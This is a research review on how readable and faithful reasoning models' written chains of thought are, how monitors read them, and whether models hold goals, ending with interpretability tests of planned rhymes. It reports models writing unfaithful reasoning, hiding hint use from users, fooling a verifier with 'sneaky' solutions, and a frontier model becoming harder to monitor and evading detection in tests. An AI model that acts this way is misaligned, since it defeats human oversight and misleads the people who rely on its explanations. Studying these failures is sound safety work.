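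In both families, the models tuned on human examples and preferences mixed languages least. R1-Zero mixed them less than R1, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to stay in one language. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used greedy decoding, which leaves out any English word that is only the second most probable token.

Most of the language mixing would not trouble a bilingual reader. Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, only 4.28% of tokens were in the other language. The most common switches covered a single phrase, such as the English word "undefined", which takes one token while its Chinese equivalents take two. The model also switched languages completely when it was stuck, but often still failed to find the solution.

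Li and colleagues then blocked all English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems, and accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, so mixing languages sometimes lowers accuracy. The 5.6-point drop probably also overstates how much accuracy must be lost to make reasoning readable. Blocking tokens removes words that the model has learned to rely on, whereas DeepSeek's reward let its model learn during training to reason without them, and its mathematics performance barely fell.

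### Does illegible reasoning help?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a researcher who posts as Jozdien reported that R1 produced a good deal of gibberish, a more serious problem than a few foreign words. The study collected three responses to each of 100 GPQA science questions, given without their answer choices, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read. R1's average illegibility score was 4.30, and 29.4% of its responses scored above 7. Some passages looked like words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

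The result for R1 did not replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code on a copy of R1 hosted by a different company. The average score fell to about 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%, which suggests that the first company had set up the model badly. Jozdien accepted this and conceded that the evidence did not support some of the paper's claims, though the results for Qwen models may depend less on the host.

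The rerun is also evidence about whether the illegible passages helped R1 reach its answers. Of the 60 least legible original responses, 42 had wrong answers. Hard questions could have caused both the gibberish and the mistakes, but on the questions with the least legible reasoning, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of those from the new host. The gibberish was therefore worse than the legible reasoning the same model could have produced.

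The gibberish might still have been better than no reasoning. Jozdien points to other results in the paper that suggest the models got some use out of it, and to a larger sample in which legibility and correctness were almost uncorrelated overall. Nostalgebraist doubts that the gibberish helped but did not test what happens when the reasoning is cut off before the gibberish begins.

Training, like faulty hosting, can cause nonsense in a model's output. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes reinforcement learning on mathematics for small models already trained on R1's reasoning. Several training setups, especially those with high sampling temperatures, produced high accuracy but also nonsensical tokens in the reasoning. A likely reason is that a high temperature inserts odd tokens into many responses, and when the answer is still right, the reward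 makes every token in the response more probable, including odd ones that contributed nothing to the answer.

### Training against a smaller checker

These studies measured legibility by counting words or asking another model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had earlier measured it with people in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and often solved a problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The decline was largest on problems the model could not solve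 reliably, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. Each round had two parts:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role, incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

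The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's training data for later rounds, so the verifier could learn to detect the tricks it had missed.

The reward put being convincing ahead of being correct. Let V′ be the verifier's score minus the average score for solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, a correct solution with a positive V′ earned V′, and an incorrect one earned −V′. Any solution with a zero or negative V′ earned −1, even if it was correct. For example, a correct solution with V′ = −0.3 earned −1, while an incorrect one with V′ = 0.1 earned −0.1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

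After several rounds, the helpful solutions reached correct answers more often than the starting model's, and people could check them just as well. But the prover solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method worked with verifiers that used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute, but it was unstable with a much smaller verifier and did not preserve legibility with one as large as the prover.

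The most useful finding is that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check, which was not obvious in advance. Existing studies define legibility inconsistently, so *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) proposes legibility to weaker models as a general measure. However, training against a checker can also produce subtler errors. The sneaky solutions that became better at fooling the verifier also became harder for the contractors to catch, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

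### Readable text that misreports the reasoning

A solution that people can easily check may still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, each time with an argument that looked coherent on its own. At least one of the two arguments was wrong, and the facts in either argument cannot explain a consistent tendency to say yes.

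Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested written reasoning more directly by planting mistakes in it. They prepared 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and programming, and had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each. They placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In the problem about Herman's birds, the planted mistake might be counting 29 days in February, which leads to 91 cups instead of 90. If the model then answers 90 without mentioning the mistake, its answer is correct and every sentence is readable, but the written reasoning supports 91.

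Han and colleagues counted a model's reasoning as faithful on a problem only if it met three conditions:

- Without the planted argument, the reasoning and answer agreed.
- With it, they also agreed, or the model explained why it had changed course.
- The planted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases failed. Faithfulness was lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in legal questions (70%). Most failures were inconsistencies after the planted argument, such as the silent correction in the birdseed example.

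The third condition makes the overall figure hard to interpret. On a literal reading, a model that points out the planted mistake and returns to its original answer also fails, because neither conclusion has changed, even though that would be good reasoning by most standards. Failures of the third condition were less common than inconsistencies, so the main finding still holds, but 49.7% doesn't measure the share of ordinary reasoning that is misleading.

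To examine the effect of training, Han and colleagues compared different versions of two models with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | MiMo | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% faithful | 65.9% faithful |
| Instruction tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Instruction tuning, then outcome-based reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |

Adding outcome-based training after instruction tuning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. But MiMo's faithfulness barely fell when it went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning (last row), so rewarding answers may not be enough to cause the drop.

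Other studies find the opposite effect. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to exam questions. When a cue influenced the answer, R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) likewise reports that training for reasoning with reinforcement learning was the strongest predictor of faithfulness in its sample, though models from xAI and Google did not fit the pattern.

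These results can all be correct because they concern different things. A model could readily mention a cue in the question and still correct a planted error without comment. Rates also vary widely within the same kind of test. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for R1 with a different set of hints. Young applied those hints to 12 open reasoning models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In earlier work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

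Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer text, which is meant for the user. Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answer texts. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the information, but the answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn that the hint had played a role.

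### Rewarding reasoning for how it reads

If outcome-based training neglects the reader, rewarding readable reasoning could help, but it would not ensure that the reasoning is faithful, because such a reward depends only on the text. If two versions of a model write the same clear explanation but only one used it to reach the answer, both get the same reward, so training does not favor the faithful version. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this point and cites evidence that reward models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations. Chua and Evans also found signs that training with reward models made responses less faithful, and suggest this as one reason the non-reasoning models did so poorly on their test.

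Rewarding faithfulness itself is hard because developers first have to measure it. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a model when its decisions depended on its written reasoning. Neither faithfulness nor the quantity that the reward targeted measurably improved. One explanation is that a model can earn such a reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, whatever the text contains. The negative result is not very strong, however, because repeated runs with one reward differed more than runs with different rewards did.

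*FaithRL* (2026) had more success by rewarding individual steps, which raised the share of steps that the evidence supported. Faithfulness here means agreement with the evidence, and a supported step may still have had no influence on the answer. The result shows that training can make written reasoning more accurate, but not that it makes the reasoning a better record of how the model reached its answer.

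Developers could instead reward only the final text for readability, without training the reasoning directly. DeepSeek partly did this with R1. The helpfulness reward covered only the closing summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the language and safety rewards covered the reasoning too. Kirchner and colleagues similarly suggest separating a model's reasoning from the proof it presents. However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on the output alone can still make the reasoning look better than it is.

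There is still a strong case for legible output, as long as readers don't assume an explanation is true because it is readable. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it, so for such tasks a legible text is enough even if it is unfaithful to the process that produced it. When the process matters, legibility is not enough, but checks that depend on reading the text still require it. Arcuschin and colleagues could see that two arguments conflicted, and Han and colleagues could detect silent corrections, only because the text had a definite meaning. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that imperfectly faithful reasoning can still be highly informative to someone monitoring a model.

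### Frontier models in 2026

Developers use written reasoning to monitor their models, usually by having another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. It requires reasoning that is legible and contains the relevant information, so monitorability can decline even if the text remains readable.

The evidence available in March 2026 was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that models had little ability to deliberately shape their written reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything from a monitor.

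In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it avoided detection. The Stack quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The overview reports a decline in what a monitor can learn but does not attribute it to gibberish or mixed languages, so rewarding readable prose would not obviously reverse the decline.

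The design of the network may also affect how much reasoning appears as text. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, letting them do more computation before writing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed, mainly because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to people. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

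## Two accounts of coherent output: learned patterns and goals

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is in effect looking for aims. The pattern account and the goal account disagree about whether language models have any. Stated loosely, either account can explain any result. A model's success could mean that it was pursuing an aim or that it had seen similar text, and its failure could mean that it pursued the aim badly or matched the wrong pattern. To be testable, each account must specify results that would count against it.

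### What each account rules out

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. One test fails because a file is missing, so the agent creates the file and runs the tests again. On the pattern account, the model produced each command because learned regularities made it probable given the preceding text. These regularities can be abstract, covering grammar, arithmetic and the behaviour of file systems, and the model may keep track internally of which files exist. The account rules out only an internal state that represents a goal, such as passing the tests, and selects actions to achieve it.

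On the goal account, the model has such a state, and the state meets three conditions:

- It exists before the outcome appears in the text.
- Changing it changes the steps before the outcome, so that they lead somewhere else.
- When something blocks the usual route, it leads the model to another route to the same outcome.

A state that represented only the topic or mood of a text could exist in advance and affect many words, but it would not lead the model to work around an obstacle. An opening that suits its ending is not enough to show that the model has a goal either, since next-token training alone can produce that.

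One well-tested state of this kind would refute the pattern account for that task. The goal account would be less plausible if the model kept to a blocked route, or if changing every candidate state did not change the earlier steps. Failing to find such a state is weaker evidence against the goal account, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

Randomness does not distinguish the two accounts. Greedy decoding makes a model deterministic without giving it a goal, and a chess program that picks at random between equally good moves is still trying to win. Many statements of the pattern account nevertheless mention randomness. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), for example, describes a language model as an "engine of stochastic inference" whose pattern completion can resemble deliberate reasoning.

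### A word, an answer, an outcome

A model could have goals at three scales. The smallest is a planned word, which the model needs for perhaps ten tokens, much as a poet may choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. The next is a planned answer, chosen before the model writes its reasoning. In the problem about Herman's birds, the model would represent "90 cups" before the working began. The largest is an outcome pursued across a task, such as getting a program to pass its tests, which can take hundreds of commands, with new outside information arriving after each one.

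Evidence at one scale does not carry over to another, because the mechanisms can differ. While a model writes a line of verse, a rhyme it has not yet written can exist only in the network's internal activity. The intended outcome of a long task is usually stated in the user's request or in a list of steps the model wrote earlier, so the model can refer to it at every token. A model could therefore plan rhymes without being able to stay on a long task, or the reverse. The software around the model can also produce persistence. If a script reruns the model until the tests pass, the whole system persists toward that outcome, even if nothing inside the model represents it.

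### The argument from form

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave the best-known argument for the pattern account in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), written when GPT-3 was new. They call its text "seemingly coherent", and their reasoning has three premises:

1. Readers find a text coherent by attributing beliefs and intentions to a writer, and they do this whether or not the writer has any.
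2. The training data contain only the forms of language, with no meanings and no listener to share thoughts with.
3. A system trained on form alone cannot acquire communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader.

They conclude that the reader supplies the coherence, while the model stitches together sequences of words according to how they usually combine.

The premise about readers is plausible and gives a good reason to distrust an impression of purpose, but it doesn't explain why some texts are more coherent than others. Readers with the same habits still find a page of shuffled sentences incoherent, and Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters easily marked faults in GPT-3's stories.

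The premise about training data was accurate for pretraining in 2021, but it applies less to preference training and outcome-based reinforcement learning. Neither method gives a model a listener in the full sense, but both base its training on something other than which words follow which.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that form alone can't produce a model of the world, and later experiments count against that claim. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes one by Charles Jin, who trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot. Late in training, the model wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. Jin then used a probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to recover which way the robot was facing. A probe can learn such a task by itself, so Jin changed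 the meanings of the robot's commands to see whether the probe would adapt. It didn't, which suggests that the language model had been tracking the robot.

Even if all three premises were true, they would not rule out goals as defined here. A chess program has no communicative intent and no model of a reader, yet it selects moves because they lead to checkmate.

In a later lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is wrong, since tuned models score far above chance on multiple-choice exams. Bender may mean that correct answers are a by-product of a process that isn't directed at truth. That reasonably describes a base model, but it fits less well once training has rewarded correct answers.

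### The argument from frequency

Another argument for learned patterns is that models do better when the right text is common. If they chose steps because those steps led to an outcome, they should do equally well on common and rare material of the same difficulty. They must therefore be relying on the frequency of patterns.

The evidence for frequency effects is strong. GPT-3's persistent use of "she" for Sally was one example. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses another, the TruthfulQA test by Lin and colleagues, in which the most frequent answer on the internet to every question is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models answered truthfully only about 38% of the time, and large models did worse than small ones. Communications of the ACM also reports that changing the order of the items in a query can produce very different answers.

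A goal-directed system could still be sensitive to frequency. Suppose a model's representation of an aim favours the right next word over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in similar contexts, the combined odds are 100 to 20 against the right word, giving it a probability of 17%. If the right word is instead 100 times as common, its probability is over 99.9%. The model's success depends heavily on frequency even though the aim contributes to every choice. Frequency effects therefore show that learned regularities matter, which is compatible with the goal account.

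Tests in which familiar patterns favor the wrong output are more informative. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of invented languages with rare or unattested combinations of features. Surface patterns from the training data often worked against the correct output. The models' output still shifted toward what the descriptions required, and some translations matched a complex answer key exactly, although performance varied between models. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that this refutes the strong claim that models only reuse surface patterns. It doesn't refute the pattern account as stated above, because following a newly described rule is different from choosing means to an end.

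*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also argues that the parrot metaphor has reached its limits, because reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output. The same reply applies, since each intermediate result adds to the context and gives the model more to apply the regularities it has learned to.

### Inferring the writer's aims

Andreas makes the best case for goals, based on the training text. People write with beliefs and aims that affect a whole document. The early words are evidence of those aims, so a model that infers the aims will better predict the later words. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations shape the text the models produce.

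Andreas first tests this in a toy world where a committee writes an encyclopedia. A third of the authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but no article by an A-author or a B-author does.

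Inferring the author makes the next statement much easier to predict. Suppose the two sets are equally large and share no statements. After one statement from A, there is a 2/3 chance that the writer is an A-author and a 1/3 chance that the writer believes everything, so the next statement comes from A with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%. After five statements from A, that probability rises to 98%, while a model that ignored the author would still assign 50%.

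Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles without labelling their authors. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

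The network had evidently inferred something about the author and used it. But the authors in this world have no goals. As Andreas acknowledges, they list facts at random, whereas real people write to achieve something. These authors therefore never have to choose between ways of reaching a goal, and a running tally of A and B statements would be enough for perfect prediction.

The studies of real text that Andreas collects narrow this gap but don't close it. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints. Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model never then wrote an instruction to pour it out. The unit represents an attitude and the beaker representation represents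 a fact, but the goal account requires a representation of a goal.

Experiments on truthfulness come closer to showing that models represent goals. When Lin and colleagues attributed the TruthfulQA answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from 38% to 58%. A prompt containing conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. Andreas takes this as evidence that models can represent an author's desire to tell the truth. However, careful prose and true statements tend to occur together on the internet, and a model could use that pattern without representing anyone's desire.

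Andreas attributes many incoherent outputs to a failure to infer or use the author's state. In one example, GPT-3's narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. The diagnosis may well be correct, but it could explain any contradiction unless someone measures the state separately. Andreas also points out that planning algorithms often search branching possibilities for as long as they need, which a fixed-depth network cannot do in general. Writing out intermediate steps eases this limit, but it uses up context and puts part of the plan in the text, where the model can follow it without any hidden state.

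### A table of ready-made replies

Some researchers go further and claim that a model must represent people's goals to predict how they will pursue them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues write that producing this continuation requires modelling both characters' beliefs, intentions and desires.

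A thought experiment shows that "requires" is too strong. In it, a giant table holds a sensible next reply for every possible conversation up to some length. A program that only looked up replies in the table could write David's reference as well as any model. Its output would be coherent, but it would plan nothing and have no state that represented a goal. If people had filled in the table, they would have done all the planning while writing the entries.

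No behavioural test could expose the giant table, since it would also have entries for blocked routes and strange requests. This is a problem for any view that assigns goals based on behaviour. In a seminar described on the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* page, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the models people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a quasi-belief is a belief that a system's behaviour can be interpreted as showing, and that Chalmers leaves open whether the belief is genuine. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, would then have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. The giant table would also have quasi-desires.

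Real networks can't be tables of this kind, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B has only about 4 × 10¹¹ adjustable numbers. A network has to reuse the same machinery in many contexts, and representing aims would be an efficient way to do so. But a set of shortcuts might also be good enough. Communications of the ACM describes a model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi journeys. It gave usable routes, but the street map they recovered from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that don't exist. When the prompt included closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes.

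Intervening on the mechanism reveals the difference between a table and a goal. Changing one table entry changes the reply to one exact conversation, while changing a state that represents a goal should change the steps in many different conversations, each in a way that suits the new goal.

### Characters with aims

A third position is that the aims in the text belong to the characters the model produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this simulation view, which had circulated on the online forum LessWrong since 2022, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They distinguish the simulator (the base model with its sampling procedure and user interface) from the characters it generates, which they call simulacra. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but in their view the simulator has none. According to *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers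 have mostly relied on this view to explain what a model's "I" refers to.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer because it starts with a range of possible characters and narrows the range as the dialogue continues. They use the game of twenty questions as an example. When a user asks the model to think of an object, they argue, it gives answers that are consistent with its previous ones without having picked an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, whereas a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

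This is a good test for ruling out a firm choice, but it can't confirm one. If the earlier answers describe a large grey animal with a trunk, the model may say "elephant" every time because nothing else fits. Greedy decoding would also produce the same object every time. Shanahan and colleagues add that a developer could easily give the model a hidden monologue in which to record its object, so that the model would have a commitment in the text.

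The simulation view is mainly about whose aims the text expresses, so it is compatible with either of the other two accounts. A model could write a schemer's lines by reproducing how schemers talk, or by representing what the schemer wants and choosing his words accordingly. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents its characters explicitly. If the network does represent a character's aim and uses that aim to choose what the character does, the goal account describes the mechanism correctly, even if the aim disappears when the scene ends.

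Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models and say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after tuning. Marks and colleagues extend the argument to tuned models. They propose that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with it. For example, when they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock goal of dangerous AI in fiction. They think training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal, so the model probably drew on a familiar type of character.

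Their explanation also fits the finding that training a model to insert security flaws into code can make it express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code. Marks and colleagues suggest that inserting flaws unasked is evidence of a malicious character, while supplying them on request is not. They also cite work on internal features that respond when people in ordinary text are secretive or sarcastic. When researchers activated these features, the Assistant showed the same traits.

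Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a model's behaviour. At one extreme, which they call the operating system view, the network only simulates the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has its own agency and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Dumas suggests an intermediate possibility in a forum post: one of their experiments might show the Assistant's preferences steering text even outside the Assistant's turn, which would give the Assistant some power over the network that simulates it.

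Other replies question the assumption that a character's aims are unreal. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters are real and that dismissing them as illusions is a category error. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) distinguishes the simulation an actor performs by pretending from the simulation a computer can run without anyone pretending, and takes the second kind as its starting point for conversational agents. This kind of simulation can produce real results. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums, and a simulated aim could similarly select real steps.

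How long an aim lasts matters for coherence. Chalmers ties quasi-agents to individual conversation threads, which would limit their aims to one conversation. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a role and really having needs and desires.

### The swindler's letter

Suppose a base model receives the first half of a letter in which a minister's widow offers a stranger a share of a frozen fortune. In the model's fluent continuation, the widow flatters the reader, asks for secrecy and mentions a small transfer fee. Every sentence serves the aim of getting money, but it is hard to say whose aim it is. The widow doesn't exist, and the person who entered the text may be a researcher studying fraud. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warn that synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable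 for it.

The letter alone is not evidence for either account. Flattery, secrecy and a fee follow one another in many real examples, so the pattern account explains it easily. The response to an obstacle is better evidence. If the reader replies that he has no bank account, asking for gift cards instead would still be a familiar move. If he says that he lives on a remote island and owns only goats, there is no standard next step, and a reply containing a clever way to turn goats into money would suggest that something was selecting means to an end.

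Shanahan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a base model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model has to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, which is harder to explain by stock phrases alone.

One way to test whether the aim belongs to the character or to the model is to end the letter and continue the text with a police report on the fraud. On the simulation view, the model should now write as a competent detective and let the swindler get caught. If the report kept steering suspicion away from the swindler for no reason in the story, the aim would have persisted without the character, which would be evidence against the idea of a simulator without goals. The letter can do harm on either view. As Shanahan and colleagues observe, someone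 who has sent real money to a real account gains little from learning that the agent was playing a role.

### Predictions

The two accounts make different predictions about five tests, as long as the tests compare outcomes rather than wording, because a model could repeat the same anchor spans in every response without aiming at any outcome. The predictions also have to be tested separately at the level of a word, an answer and a whole task.

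| Test | Pattern account | Goal account | Simulation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an internal representation | Changes related words, but the earlier steps do not reorganise around a new end | The earlier steps change so that they lead to the new end | Changing the character changes the aims that appear in the text |
| Blocking the expected route | The model continues along the usual route or fails, unless the detour is also familiar | The model finds another route, even an unfamiliar one | The character finds another route if such a character would, and otherwise fails |
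| Regenerating an answer from the same point | Any continuation that fits the text can appear, including ones with different endings | The wording varies, but an ending already chosen stays the same | Characters and endings vary, but less as the text narrows the options |
| Moving to unfamiliar material | Success falls as the text becomes rarer, even if the task is no harder | The aim survives, although the model may carry it out less well | Behaviour holds up as long as the character remains recognisable |
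| Repeating a task many times | Results follow the common patterns, and any agreement disappears when those patterns change | Results cluster around one outcome, even when the routes and the wording of the task differ | Results cluster while the character stays the same, and shift when the prompt suggests another |

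## Tests inside the model: is a later word planned in advance?

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test the goal account directly by looking for a representation of an outcome inside the model and changing it. So far they have mostly done this with single words, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. They look for latent planning, in which an internal representation of a future word or idea causes both that word or idea and the text leading to it.

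### Reading and changing a hidden state

Most language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. After every layer, each token position has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each state. Components called attention heads copy information only from earlier positions to later ones. If a model has a plan for a later word, it must be somewhere in these states.

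Researchers can look for a plan with a probe, the tool Jin used to read the robot's direction. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used 1,000 rhyming couplets to train probes to predict the word the model would use to end the second line from its hidden state at the end of the first.

Probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers change a hidden state and observe the output. In activation patching, they copy a state from one run of the model into another. One of Ma and Rui's prompts has a first line ending in "fright" and a second line that begins "and hoped that". They ran the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright", saved a hidden state from that run and inserted it into the "fright" run. In one case the model then continued with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

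Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, calculated the vector from many first lines with the same rhyme:

s = 1.5 × (average state for lines ending in "-ain" − average state for lines ending in "-ick")

Averaging over many lines removes most of what is specific to one line, such as its topic, and leaves the part due to the rhyme. The researchers then added s at a single position in a line ending in "brick" and checked whether the next line rhymed with "rain".

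For finer control, researchers train an auxiliary network, such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activity into features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then set the feature's activation to zero (ablation) or multiply it.

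### Why a readable word is not yet a plan

Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the number five steps ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan for that number, because adding two at each step is enough. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to argue that being able to decode a future word is too weak a test. They require an internal representation that meets two conditions:

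- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later on, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to produce text that prepares for that word.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might prevent it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so the representation doesn't need to influence the word before "Austin".

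Hanna and Ameisen also show how a probe can mislead. In 2025, Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of a model's response from the model's state at the end of the prompt, and treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with children's stories, giving each model an opening sentence and asking for a second one that introduced a new animal. For Llama 3 8B, the probe predicted which of four common animals would appear fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

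They then replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal stayed the same. This doesn't fully rule out planning, because the model could still read the rest of the prompt, and other positions may have held the same information. But the words before the animal didn't point to a particular one either. For example, in one continuation "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, and many other animals could be small and curious.

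### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

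When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending also changed, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads up to something abstract. When they injected a representation of "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the context, the model ended the line with "green". The "rabbit" representation therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which they based on this experiment.

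Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, and the kind of transcoder the experiment used takes days to train even for a modest-sized model. Lindsey and colleagues also didn't analyse the last word of the first line, which later turned out to be the more important position in most open models.

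### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in a simpler setting, using five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The test included 353 descriptions that called for "a" and 105 that called for "an".

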